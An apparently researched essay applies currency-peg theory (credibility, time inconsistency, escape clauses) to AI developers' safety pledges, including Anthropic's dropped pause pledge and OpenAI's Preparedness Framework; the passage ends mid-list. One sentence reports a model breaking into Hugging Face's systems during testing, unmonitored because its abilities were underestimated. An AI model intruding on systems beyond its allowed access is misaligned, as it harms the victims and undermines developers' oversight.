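# Currency pegs and speculative attacks as a model for trusting AI developers' safety pledges

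## How currency pegs work and what AI developers have pledged

A currency peg is a government's public promise to keep its currency at a stated price in another currency. Hong Kong's authorities, for instance, promise to keep the Hong Kong dollar near 7.80 to the US dollar, within a range of 7.75 to 7.85. Such promises are common. Hiraki and Rhouzlane (2026) report that 81 economies anchor their monetary policy to an exchange rate in *How to Operationalize an Exchange Rate Peg*, an International Monetary Fund guide for central bankers.

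Governments sometimes break these promises, and traders who see it coming can make a lot of money. Economists have therefore spent decades working out when people believe a peg, when it survives and how it fails. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have also publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold back when their safeguards fall short. They may later want to break these promises, and the theory of pegs may help us judge how far to trust them.

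### How a central bank keeps a peg

A fixed exchange rate is useful to anyone who trades across a border. *Exchange Rate Regimes* (Stone, Anderson and Veyrune, 2008) gives the example of a surfboard shop on a Pacific island that orders from California in March for delivery in July. If the local currency is pegged to the US dollar, the owner knows what the boards will cost in local money.

Governments also peg to gain credibility. A central bank with a history of inflation can borrow credibility from the central bank that issues the anchor currency, the one it pegs to. Arvai and Duque Gabriel (2024) estimated the credibility of 170 economies between 1950 and 2019 and found that committing to a peg persistently lowered inflation and raised growth. Less credible countries gained more, so the governments with the most to gain from a peg are often those whose promise to keep it is hardest to trust.

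A central bank keeps this promise by buying and selling its own currency. Suppose a country pegs its crown at 10 US cents, and more people want to swap crowns for dollars than the other way round. Without intervention, the crown would fall. The central bank prevents this by buying crowns at 10 cents each with dollars from its reserves, the stock of foreign currency it holds for this purpose. When the pressure runs the other way, it sells crowns for dollars. That can get expensive, but the bank can always issue more crowns, whereas its dollars can run out.

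The second tool is the interest rate. A higher rate makes crowns more attractive to hold and more expensive to borrow. Where money moves freely across borders, the home rate has to equal the anchor country's rate plus a premium for the extra risk of holding crowns. If the central bank sets it lower, money leaves and the reserves drain. Hiraki and Rhouzlane describe a trade-off in which selling reserves suits a temporary shock, but a lasting one calls for higher rates because the bank would otherwise have to keep selling. Using interest rates to defend the peg means the central bank can no longer set them to suit conditions at home. If the anchor country raises rates, the pegging country has to follow, even if it is in a recession.

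Some pegs bind governments more tightly than others. Under a hard peg, as Stone and colleagues define it, a country either adopts another country's currency, as Panama did with the US dollar, or runs a currency board, as Hong Kong does. The law requires a currency board to hold foreign assets worth at least as much as the local currency in circulation plus the banks' reserves. Soft pegs have no such legal backing and tend not to last as long.

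### What devaluation does, and who profits

A government devalues its currency when it lowers the price at which the currency is pegged. Moving the crown from 10 cents to 8.5, for example, is a 15% devaluation. The country's exports become cheaper abroad, and imports become more expensive at home. The textbook chapter *Policy Effects with Fixed Exchange Rates* lists the usual results as higher output, lower unemployment and a better trade balance, which can make devaluation appealing to a government facing an election in a slump.

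A devaluation hurts people who buy imported goods, people with savings in crowns, and above all people who owe dollars. After a 15% devaluation, a dollar debt costs nearly 18% more crowns to repay. Hiraki and Rhouzlane point out that a peg makes this worse over time, because a fixed rate encourages people to borrow in foreign currency, and those debts make the peg very costly to leave.

Traders can profit from a devaluation by selling the currency before it happens. Suppose a trader borrows 10 million crowns and swaps them at the official price for $1 million. If the government then devalues the crown to 8.5 cents, buying back 10 million crowns costs $850,000, and the trader keeps $150,000 less the interest on the loan. If the peg holds, the trader swaps the dollars back and loses only the interest. The investor George Soros made this trade against the British pound in 1992, when Britain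 had tied the pound to the German mark. According to a Macmillan textbook, his fund borrowed billions of pounds and exchanged them for marks, a trade he later called "a one-way bet". The Bank of England sold the marks to prop up the pound, but the defence failed on September 16, at an estimated cost of £4 billion.

When many traders sell at once in the expectation that a peg will fail, economists call it a speculative attack.

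### Credibility and the price of doubt

Credibility, as economists use the word, is the probability that observers give to a promise being kept. It describes what people believe about the promiser, and they may be wrong. If traders think a peg has an 80% chance of lasting the year, they see a 20% chance of devaluation, and they will want compensation for holding the currency in the meantime. The compensation is visible in the gap between interest rates at home and in the anchor country:

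interest gap ≈ probability of devaluation × size of devaluation

With a 20% chance of a 15% devaluation, the gap is 0.20 × 15%, or 3 percentage points a year. If dollar deposits pay 4%, crown deposits must pay about 7%. Borrowers in the pegging country pay this extra interest when depositors doubt the peg, even in years when the government keeps it.

Rose and Svensson (1991), in *Expected and Predicted Realignments*, worked out a more careful version for currencies that may move within a narrow band. Part of the interest gap then reflects how traders expect the currency to move within the band. Subtracting an estimate of that expected movement from the gap gives the expected rate of devaluation, which is the probability of a devaluation per unit of time multiplied by its expected size.

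The formula gives only the product of a devaluation's probability and its size, so a gap of 3 points fits a 10% chance of a 30% devaluation as well as it fits the case above. The time horizon also matters. Drazen (2003), in *Interest Rate Defense against Speculative Attack as a Signal*, calculates that if traders expect a 0.5% devaluation overnight, the central bank needs an annual interest rate of more than 500% to make betting against the currency unprofitable. (Half a percent a day, compounded over 365 days, comes to 517%.) Sweden's overnight rate reached 500% in September 1992.

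Investors may also demand a premium for bearing risk, in which case the gap overstates their doubt. This problem seems to have been modest for narrow bands in Europe. Rose and Svensson cite an earlier calculation by Svensson in which the premium is at most a fifth of the gap when the expected devaluation is 10%, even for very cautious investors. In developing countries, the premium is usually positive and varies considerably, according to Hiraki and Rhouzlane, and it includes compensation for the risk that the government will default on its debts.

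The evidence that interest gaps predict currency movements is mixed. Rose and Svensson looked at the French franc against the German mark from 1979 to 1990, a period with six official changes in the central rate. In theory, each extra percentage point on the interest gap should go with an extra point of depreciation. They found 0.94 points for the franc, but for other European currencies against the mark the figure was far from 1, ranging from -1.04 to 0.33. An interest gap is therefore a rough gauge of doubt about a peg, but it is public, it updates daily, and the people who set it lose money when they are wrong.

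### What AI developers have pledged

The main AI safety pledges are frontier safety frameworks, which are AI developers' published policies on testing their most capable models for severe risks and responding to the results. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, these policies cover only catastrophic risks and leave the everyday harms of existing systems to other policies.

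In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Most begin with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that are supposed to trigger stronger safeguards. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The developer commits to testing whether a model is close to a threshold, and to adding safeguards if it is. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, while others limit what users can get the model to do. The frameworks also include rules on who makes decisions, who checks them, and how the company may change the policy.

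The frameworks differ most on what happens when safeguards fall short. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve and for halting development in eight. All twelve provide for the company to update the policy.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level, and the designation required stronger safeguards. One of these, new monitoring that samples every token (roughly, every word fragment) a model processes, adds about 20% to the computing bill, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

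The pledges themselves go back to July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave the White House voluntary commitments that included security testing of models before release. The companies' own frameworks followed:

- Anthropic put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on September 19, 2023. The version history that Anthropic (2023) maintains runs to version 3.3 of May 2026, by way of a complete rewrite in February 2026 that dropped an earlier pause pledge.
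- OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework in a beta version dated December 18, 2023, and replaced it with a second version, announced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the document again.
- Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and had reached version 3.0 by December 2025.

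Also in May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks of this kind. By METR's count, four more have joined since. Another accord followed at the White House in September 2026.

Some of these pledges are no longer voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond the law.

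### Matching the parts of a peg to the parts of a pledge

A brief search of preprints and the wider web found no earlier work that applies the theory of currency pegs to AI developers' pledges, so the mapping below is an argument that still needs to be tested.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the most closely related work. It uses international relations theory to examine how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Two of the paper's worries also apply to companies. The first is that the gains from breaking a promise may grow until a penalty that looks large today is trivial. The second is that whoever made the promise may change, because new people take charge or the same people change their goals.

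| Part | In a peg | In a safety pledge | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A stated exchange rate | Adequate safeguards on any model that crosses a capability threshold | Doubtful: anyone can look up an exchange rate, but "adequate" takes judgement |
| Promiser | A government and its central bank | An AI developer | Good |
| Doubters | Currency traders | Researchers, staff, customers, rivals, governments | Doubtful: few of them gain money by being right |
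| Reserves | Foreign currency | Money, computing power and any lead over rivals | Doubtful: no agreed measure, and doubters cannot buy them up |
| Attack | A mass sale of the currency | A rival's release, or pressure from investors to ship | Doubtful: rivals want to win customers, whether or not the pledge breaks |
| Defence | Selling reserves, raising interest rates | Delaying a release, paying for safeguards | Fair |
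| Exit cost | Lost reputation, dearer foreign debts | Lost reputation, departing staff, legal trouble where a law applies | Fair, but hard to size |

Four of the seven matches are doubtful, three of them for the same reason. In a currency market, the people who doubt the promise can also break it by buying the reserves, and they profit if they succeed. With a safety pledge, different people fill these roles. A researcher who suspects that a developer will drop its pledge has no obvious way to profit from that suspicion, and a rival that makes the pledge expensive to keep may have no opinion about whether the developer will keep it.

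The table has no counterpart to the interest rate, and that gap matters as much as any row. Nobody can look up a market premium for the risk that a developer will abandon its framework, so there is no equivalent of the 3 percentage points. The developer also doesn't pay for doubt every month, as a half-trusted government does.

### Three questions inside "can it be trusted?"

People who ask whether a pledge can be trusted usually conflate three questions: whether the developer wants to keep it, whether the developer can bear the losses from keeping it, and whether anyone could detect a breach.

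The literature on pegs separates the first two because pegs fail in both ways. Some governments run out of reserves, as several did in East Asia in the late 1990s. Others still have the means to defend the peg but decide not to use them. In 1992 Britain raised its interest rate from 10% to 12% and then to 15%, but the government was reluctant to go as high as Sweden had because the economy was weak.

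Outsiders find it hard to tell these cases apart in advance. In Drazen's model, a government weighs the harm from defending the peg against the harm it would suffer from abandoning it. Traders can't see how much abandoning the peg matters to the government, so they have to infer it from behaviour. A government that puts up with painful interest rates seems to care a lot about its promise. But it may also have chosen high rates because its reserves are nearly gone, so the rates can make traders more confident that it wants to keep the peg and less confident that it can. Similarly, a developer that delays a release may be honouring its framework despite a real sacrifice, or its product may not be ready.

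The third question hardly comes up for an ordinary peg, since anyone can check the exchange rate. Hiraki and Rhouzlane treat this as essential: for a peg to do its job, the public must be able to observe in real time that the authorities are keeping to it. AI pledges are a long way from that. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023)

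 makes the point that the credibility of AI commitments is hard to assess because the tasks involved are complex and difficult to evaluate, and suggests that it may be more useful to judge an organisation's trustworthiness by other evidence than its explicit promises.

Developers themselves can't always be sure what their models can do, whereas a central bank always knows its exchange rate. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during testing. Constantin reported that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

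The answers also depend on one another. Concern for its reputation gives a developer a reason to keep its pledge only if it expects someone to notice a breach. And a developer that sincerely wants to keep its pledge may still drop it if it can't spare a fifth of its computing power while a rival is catching up.

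## The temptation to break a promise, and clauses that allow it

A government can have good reason to make a promise and, later, equally good reason to break it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But everyone can see that once families live on the plain, the government will want to protect them. So people build, and the government pays for the defences after all. Its goals haven't changed, but now that the houses are there, building the defences serves those goals better than keeping the promise.

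A government that pegs its currency can also be tempted to break its promise. It wants workers and firms to believe the peg will hold, because they will then settle for smaller rises in wages and prices. Once they have signed their contracts, a surprise devaluation would make the country's exports cheaper and create jobs.

### The temptation in numbers

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, wrote the problem down as a loss function, a formula that scores how bad an outcome is for the government. They had inflation in mind, but the idea carries over to pegs. Let d be the devaluation in percent, and e the devaluation that people expected when they signed their contracts. With numbers invented for illustration:

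loss = 0.2 × d² − 2 × (d − e)

The first term is the harm from devaluing, such as more expensive imports and heavier dollar debts. It grows with the square of d, so doubling the devaluation quadruples the harm. The second term is the gain in jobs, which comes only from the unexpected part of a devaluation because wages and prices already allow for the rest.

Suppose people believe the peg, so e is 0. Each extra point of devaluation adds 2 to the gain and 0.4 × d to the harm, and the two balance at a devaluation of 5%. The government's losses are then as follows (a negative loss is a gain):

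| | Government keeps the peg | Government devalues by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| People expect the peg to hold | 0 | −5 |
| People expect a 5% devaluation | 10 | 5 |

Whatever people expect, the government does better by 5 if it devalues. People can work this out too, so they expect the devaluation, and the government ends up with a loss of 5 because it suffers the harm and gets no extra jobs. It would prefer the top left corner, where it keeps a peg that people believe, but it can't get there just by announcing a peg. The worst corner is the bottom left, where the government keeps a peg that nobody trusts and exporters pay wages that workers set in expectation of a devaluation that never comes.

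### What it costs to leave

A government that abandons a peg usually suffers some loss, C, to its reputation, legal position or finances. In the example, the government keeps the peg if C is more than 5. More generally, a government keeps a peg only while it would lose less than C by doing so.

The government's loss from keeping the peg grows in a slump, when jobs matter more. If the 2 in the formula rises to 6, the government's best devaluation is 15%, and its loss from keeping the peg is 45. A government with a C of 20 would therefore keep its peg in ordinary years and drop it in the slump. Someone who had watched it keep the peg through ten ordinary years would know only that C was at least 5.

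Barro and Gordon suggested that C comes from lost reputation. If the government devalues, people expect it to do so again, and it loses 5 a year until they trust it again. Suppose that takes one year, and the government counts next year's losses at 90% of this year's. Then C is 4.5, slightly less than the 5 it gains by devaluing, and the peg fails. If trust takes two years to return, C is 4.5 + 4.05, or 8.55, and the peg holds. Whether the peg holds therefore depends largely on how long people would distrust the government after a devaluation, and on whether the minister expects to still be in office during that time.

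The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which provides banking services to central banks, has published an argument that a central bank more tempted to break its promises may defend its peg harder. Such a bank has a worse time-inconsistency problem and would do so badly without a peg that it may value the peg more.

In the example, doubling the weight on jobs from 2 to 4 raises the gain from devaluing from 5 to 20. It also raises the loss from each year without trust to 20, so if trust takes two years to return, C rises from 8.55 to 34.2. The gap between C and the temptation grows from 3.55 to 14.2, so the central bank would tolerate up to 14.2 of extra harm from high interest rates before devaluing. This depends on people withholding trust for long enough. If they trust the bank again after a year, a more tempted bank is more willing to abandon the peg.

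### Escape clauses

Keeping a currency peg in a deep slump may be a bad idea. Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, studied a compromise in which the authorities follow a simple rule in normal times and override it in exceptional ones. Such an escape clause is a stated condition under which the promiser may depart from the promise.

Suppose a slump comes one year in ten, and nobody knows which year when they sign their contracts. The government may devalue by 15% in a slump without penalty, but pays C if it devalues at any other time. People then expect an average devaluation of 1.5%. In ordinary years this costs the government 3, because wages allow for a devaluation that doesn't happen. In a slump it gains 36. Its average loss over the years compares like this:

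| Policy | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|
| No promise: devalue by 5% in ordinary years, 15% in slumps | 5.4 |
| Never devalue | 0 |
| Devalue by 15% in slumps only | −0.9 |

The clause does slightly better than a rigid peg, and much better than no promise. But it works only if the public can see whether there is a slump. If the government is the sole judge, it can declare one every year and never incur C. People will realise this, and the average loss will go back to 5.4.

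The trigger also has to be outside the government's control, or the government could create its own excuse to abandon the peg. A copper-exporting country might use a collapse in the world copper price, which anyone can look up and no small country can cause alone. A "serious deterioration in economic conditions" would be a poor trigger, because people could disagree about whether it had happened and the government's own policies could cause it.

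*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) proposes an arrangement that needs no defined trigger. The government hands policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but it can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. The penalty is worth accepting only when a shock is large. The banker anticipates this and, after a large shock, gives way just enough to avoid being overruled.

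In the peg example, a C of 20 does the same sorting. The government leaves in a slump and stays in an ordinary year, and nobody has to define a slump. The drawback is that it really does pay the 20. Averaged over ten years that is 2 a year, which turns the gain of 0.9 into a loss of 1.1. (Escape clauses can also tempt traders to create the emergency that lets the government out, which is one way for an attack to become self-fulfilling.)

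### The same rule for a pause pledge

A pause pledge is a developer's promise to stop training or release if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place. The developer gets much of the benefit early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. He sees similar effects, though less often, with customers and the media. Amodei has a stake in this account, but even a sceptic could accept that safety promises help with hiring.

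By the time a model reaches a threshold, the developer already has these recruits, and its only remaining reason to keep the promise is to avoid whatever it would lose by breaking it. It also now gives up more by delaying, because the models that cross thresholds are the most capable ones and probably the most valuable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with "effective scaleup", which multiplies growth in computing power by growth in the efficiency of algorithms. If the normal rate is 9-fold a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold. A six-week delay then means forgoing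 about 1.7-fold growth, compared with 1.3-fold at the normal rate. If a rival is also moving at the doubled speed, a developer that delays for six weeks loses much more ground to it than it would have before.

A developer's C, which includes lost trust and departing staff, is hard to quantify. Anthropic has certainly lost some goodwill. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before its November 2026 stock market debut, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day. But their main complaint was that Anthropic was speeding the industry towards AI that builds better AI, so these events are weak evidence of how much a developer loses by dropping a pledge.

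There is slightly better evidence on the cost of delay. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

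If investors had thought a six-week delay would do serious damage, the shares should have fallen. But this was one morning's trading in a newly listed company, after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Investors may also have taken the delay as a sign that the company was strong enough to wait. Their reaction doesn't show that they would accept a six-month delay as readily if a rival were about to overtake the company.

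### How Anthropic's pause pledge came and went

Anthropic (2023) presented the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment to a concrete framework that would evolve over time. The policy covered catastrophic risks, such as a model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company promised to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever it could not keep up with the safety measures they required.

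Anthropic allowed itself an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor, like a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help in the defence. It could then imagine loosening its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case in public as far as possible. This was narrow for an escape clause. An ordinary competitor with a good product would not have triggered it, and Anthropic would have had to persuade someone else that the emergency was real.

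The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but made the surrounding rules more flexible. Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also moved from lists of specific safeguards towards descriptions of what safeguards should achieve.

The text that became Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also widened the exception, from a rogue state to another developer that passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, since doing so would add little to the total risk. In return, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

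Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the pause pledge. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

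Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, more power over outside reviews. Version 3.3 revised a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and is still the newest on the policy page, which Anthropic updated on December 2.

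An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the pause pledge. Its commitments are competitor-contingent, which means they bind a developer only if its rivals behave in a stated way. They refer to "highly capable" models, those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
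| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

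This table omits the case that worries people most, in which a rival with weak safeguards is close behind Anthropic. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because it has no significant lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. One such rival is enough to remove the duty, even if the others are careful.

The exit-cost rule helps explain this. Anthropic promises to delay when it is well ahead or when all its close competitors are being careful too, and in both cases a delay would hurt it relatively little. It makes no such promise for cases where a delay would hurt it a lot. The company could therefore well keep these promises, but they don't cover the situation in which outsiders would most want one.

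The change also reversed the burden of proof. The second version bound Anthropic unless a rival's behaviour released it, whereas the current one binds it only if there is clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell, and in those cases the pledge no longer binds it.

If Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must still get explicit approval of the risk report from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It must also publish its reasoning about competitors. These requirements resemble Lohmann's penalty for overruling the central banker, although the people who impose the penalty belong to the same organisation as the people who bear it.

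### Was it right to drop the pledge?

Anthropic's main defence is that developers face a collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and everyone ends up worse off. It argues that the total risk from AI depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the paused developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet, but looks likely enough to prepare for.

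This is a reasonable argument for some kind of exception. It less clearly justifies removing the pledge, because the second version already had an exception for careless rivals. Anthropic now describes the old policy as applying "without regard to" whether other developers did the same, which leaves out that exception.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the rewrite at Anthropic, shares the company's concern about collective action, and both also argue that the old pledge distorted incentives. That seems plausible, because if finding that a model has crossed a threshold means halting the company's main product, everyone involved has a reason to find that it hasn't. They may defend a favourable reading of a vague threshold instead of describing the risk plainly. A company may be more willing to admit a danger if doing so doesn't automatically require it to stop.

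Writers at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, also prefer candour to pledges that developers would not keep. The theory partly supports this view. If the cost of pausing was going to exceed C, the pledge would have failed when it mattered, and until then governments and employees would have relied on protection that didn't exist. By withdrawing the pledge early, Anthropic gave them time to look for other protection.

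Critics reply that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding. The documents partly support both sides. In the first version, the company promised "clear expectations and accountability", and in the summary of version 2.2 it called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But it had also said from the start that the framework would evolve. Anyone who read the whole document knew that Anthropic could change it, but a new recruit in 2023 may not have expected the company to change that commitment.

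The critics have the stronger case when it comes to people who joined Anthropic, or defended it in public, partly because of the pledge. Like people who signed contracts expecting no devaluation, they can't undo what they did now that the pledge is gone. Anthropic announced the change openly and before the promise fell due, which is much better than breaking it secretly, but it had already benefited from the pledge for more than two years. The AI Safety Index, which grades developers' safety practices, has found a retreat from safety commitments across the industry.

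How much protection people lost depends on what Anthropic would have done under the old pledge, which nobody can observe. The six-week delay in November 2026 suggests that the company will sometimes hold back without being obliged to. Amodei also writes that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do admirable things. None of this shows what Anthropic would do if a pause meant losing its position at the frontier.

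### Is a rival's conduct a good trigger?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework and may change or remove this clause.

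OpenAI's clause is closer to a traditional escape clause than Anthropic's current commitments are. OpenAI remains bound until a rival releases a system, which outsiders can at least see. They can also hold OpenAI to its promise to announce any adjustment. Anthropic's scenarios depend on what competitors "will soon develop", which usually only the competitors know. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, would itself decide whether a rival's system was high-risk and whether the rival's safeguards were comparable.

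A good trigger should be outside the promiser's control, as the copper price is for a copper exporter. A rival's conduct is mostly outside a developer's control, but not entirely. Anthropic can't make another company release a dangerous model, but it can make such a release more likely by releasing stronger models of its own and forcing others to hurry. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A leading developer that uses its rivals' haste as an excuse may have caused some of that haste.

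The larger problem is that the developer judges whether its own conditions have been met. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether it had crossed the automated-research threshold on which the competitor commitments depend. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the decision through the company's stock market listing documents. On November 2, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. On November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The last two statements can both be true because the policy allows the company to count a doubling of progress that it only expects.

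Anthropic deserves some credit, because a company that only wanted to avoid obligations could have waited for more data. But Anthropic made the announcement in a listing document, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. Anthropic also did not say which future models it had in mind.

METR, an outside evaluator, tried to check the judgement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low in mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that METR calculated from the unredacted figures that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the 2 that the policy requires. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

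So even people with unusual access found the question very close, and the public has much less to go on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That may well be right, but it means that competition gives a developer an excuse for breaking a pledge and also makes that excuse hard to check.

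This was a judgement about Anthropic's own models. To apply the competitor commitments, Anthropic also has to judge how close its rivals are and how good their safeguards are, with far less information. Now that it considers the research threshold met, its judgement of rivals may well determine whether its commitments require a delay.

Anthropic can also change the wording. In July 2026 it revised the threshold so that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It published the change and explained that the threshold was meant to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement and had proved hard to define. The board must approve such revisions in consultation with the trust, but nobody outside the company has to agree, and the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. A government with similar power over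 its escape clause would have little need to fake a slump, because it could change the definition overnight.

Competition seems to affect what Anthropic is willing to promise. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law under which developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the shorter period hopelessly inadequate. Even if it takes six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous capabilities, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

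Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step, so Anthropic might agree to wait longer on its own. Still, it is prepared to wait four to six times the 14 days if its rivals have to wait too, which supports its claim that competition makes restraint harder. If Anthropic keeps the 14-day promise, outsiders will therefore learn very little about whether it would keep one that required a large sacrifice.

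## Targets that outsiders can check

A central bank that wants to convince people it will keep inflation low can promise to hold the exchange rate or to limit the growth of the money supply. Either promise would restrain prices if kept. But anyone can check the exchange rate at any time, whereas money supply figures arrive late and are only loosely related to prices. Many economists thought this gave the exchange rate an advantage. Sceptics agreed that it was easier to observe but questioned why that would make a government behave better.

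Atkeson and Kehoe (2001), in *The Advantage of Transparent Instruments of Monetary Policy*, gave a formal answer. In their model, people see a government's choice of exchange rate directly. If the government controls money growth instead, people see only the inflation that results:

inflation = money growth + random shock

High inflation may then mean that the government cheated, or that it was unlucky.

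Take again the government that gains 5 by breaking its promise and loses 8.55 if people then distrust it for two years. With a peg, people are certain to notice a devaluation, so the government keeps its promise. Now suppose it has promised zero inflation through slow money growth, and could get the same gain of 5 by secretly adding 5 points to inflation. Suppose also that random shocks to inflation follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. People have to choose a level of inflation at which they stop trusting the government:

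| People stop trusting the government if inflation exceeds | Chance of this if it is honest | Chance of this if it cheats | Expected extra cost of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 27% | 1.9 |
| 2.5% | 31% | 69% | 3.3 |
| 0% | 50% | 84% | 2.9 |

The last column is the difference between the two chances, multiplied by 8.55. It peaks at 3.3, less than the 5 the government gains by cheating, so the government cheats whatever threshold people choose. With a threshold of 2.5%, people would also punish an honest government in nearly one year out of three.

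Atkeson and Kehoe found that even under the best possible money target, inflation swings at random between low and high phases, because people must sometimes punish the government for bad luck to keep the threat of punishment credible. The best peg avoids these swings. But if the government can bind itself completely, nobody needs to watch it for cheating, so the peg loses this advantage and the government should choose whichever target exposes it to smaller shocks.

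### Why committed governments choose to be watched

Governments can choose how visible their promises are, and the choice may itself be informative. Canavan and Tommasi (1997), in *On the Credibility of Alternative Exchange-Rate Regimes*, started from Barro and Gordon's model and made two changes. People don't know how serious the government is about stopping inflation, and they can monitor the exchange rate more easily than other targets. The argument goes like this:

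1. The government, which knows whether it is serious, announces an exchange-rate target or a money target.
2. It sets its policy. A serious government sticks to the target, and a less serious one is tempted to inflate.
3. People look at whatever they can see and revise their opinion of the government.
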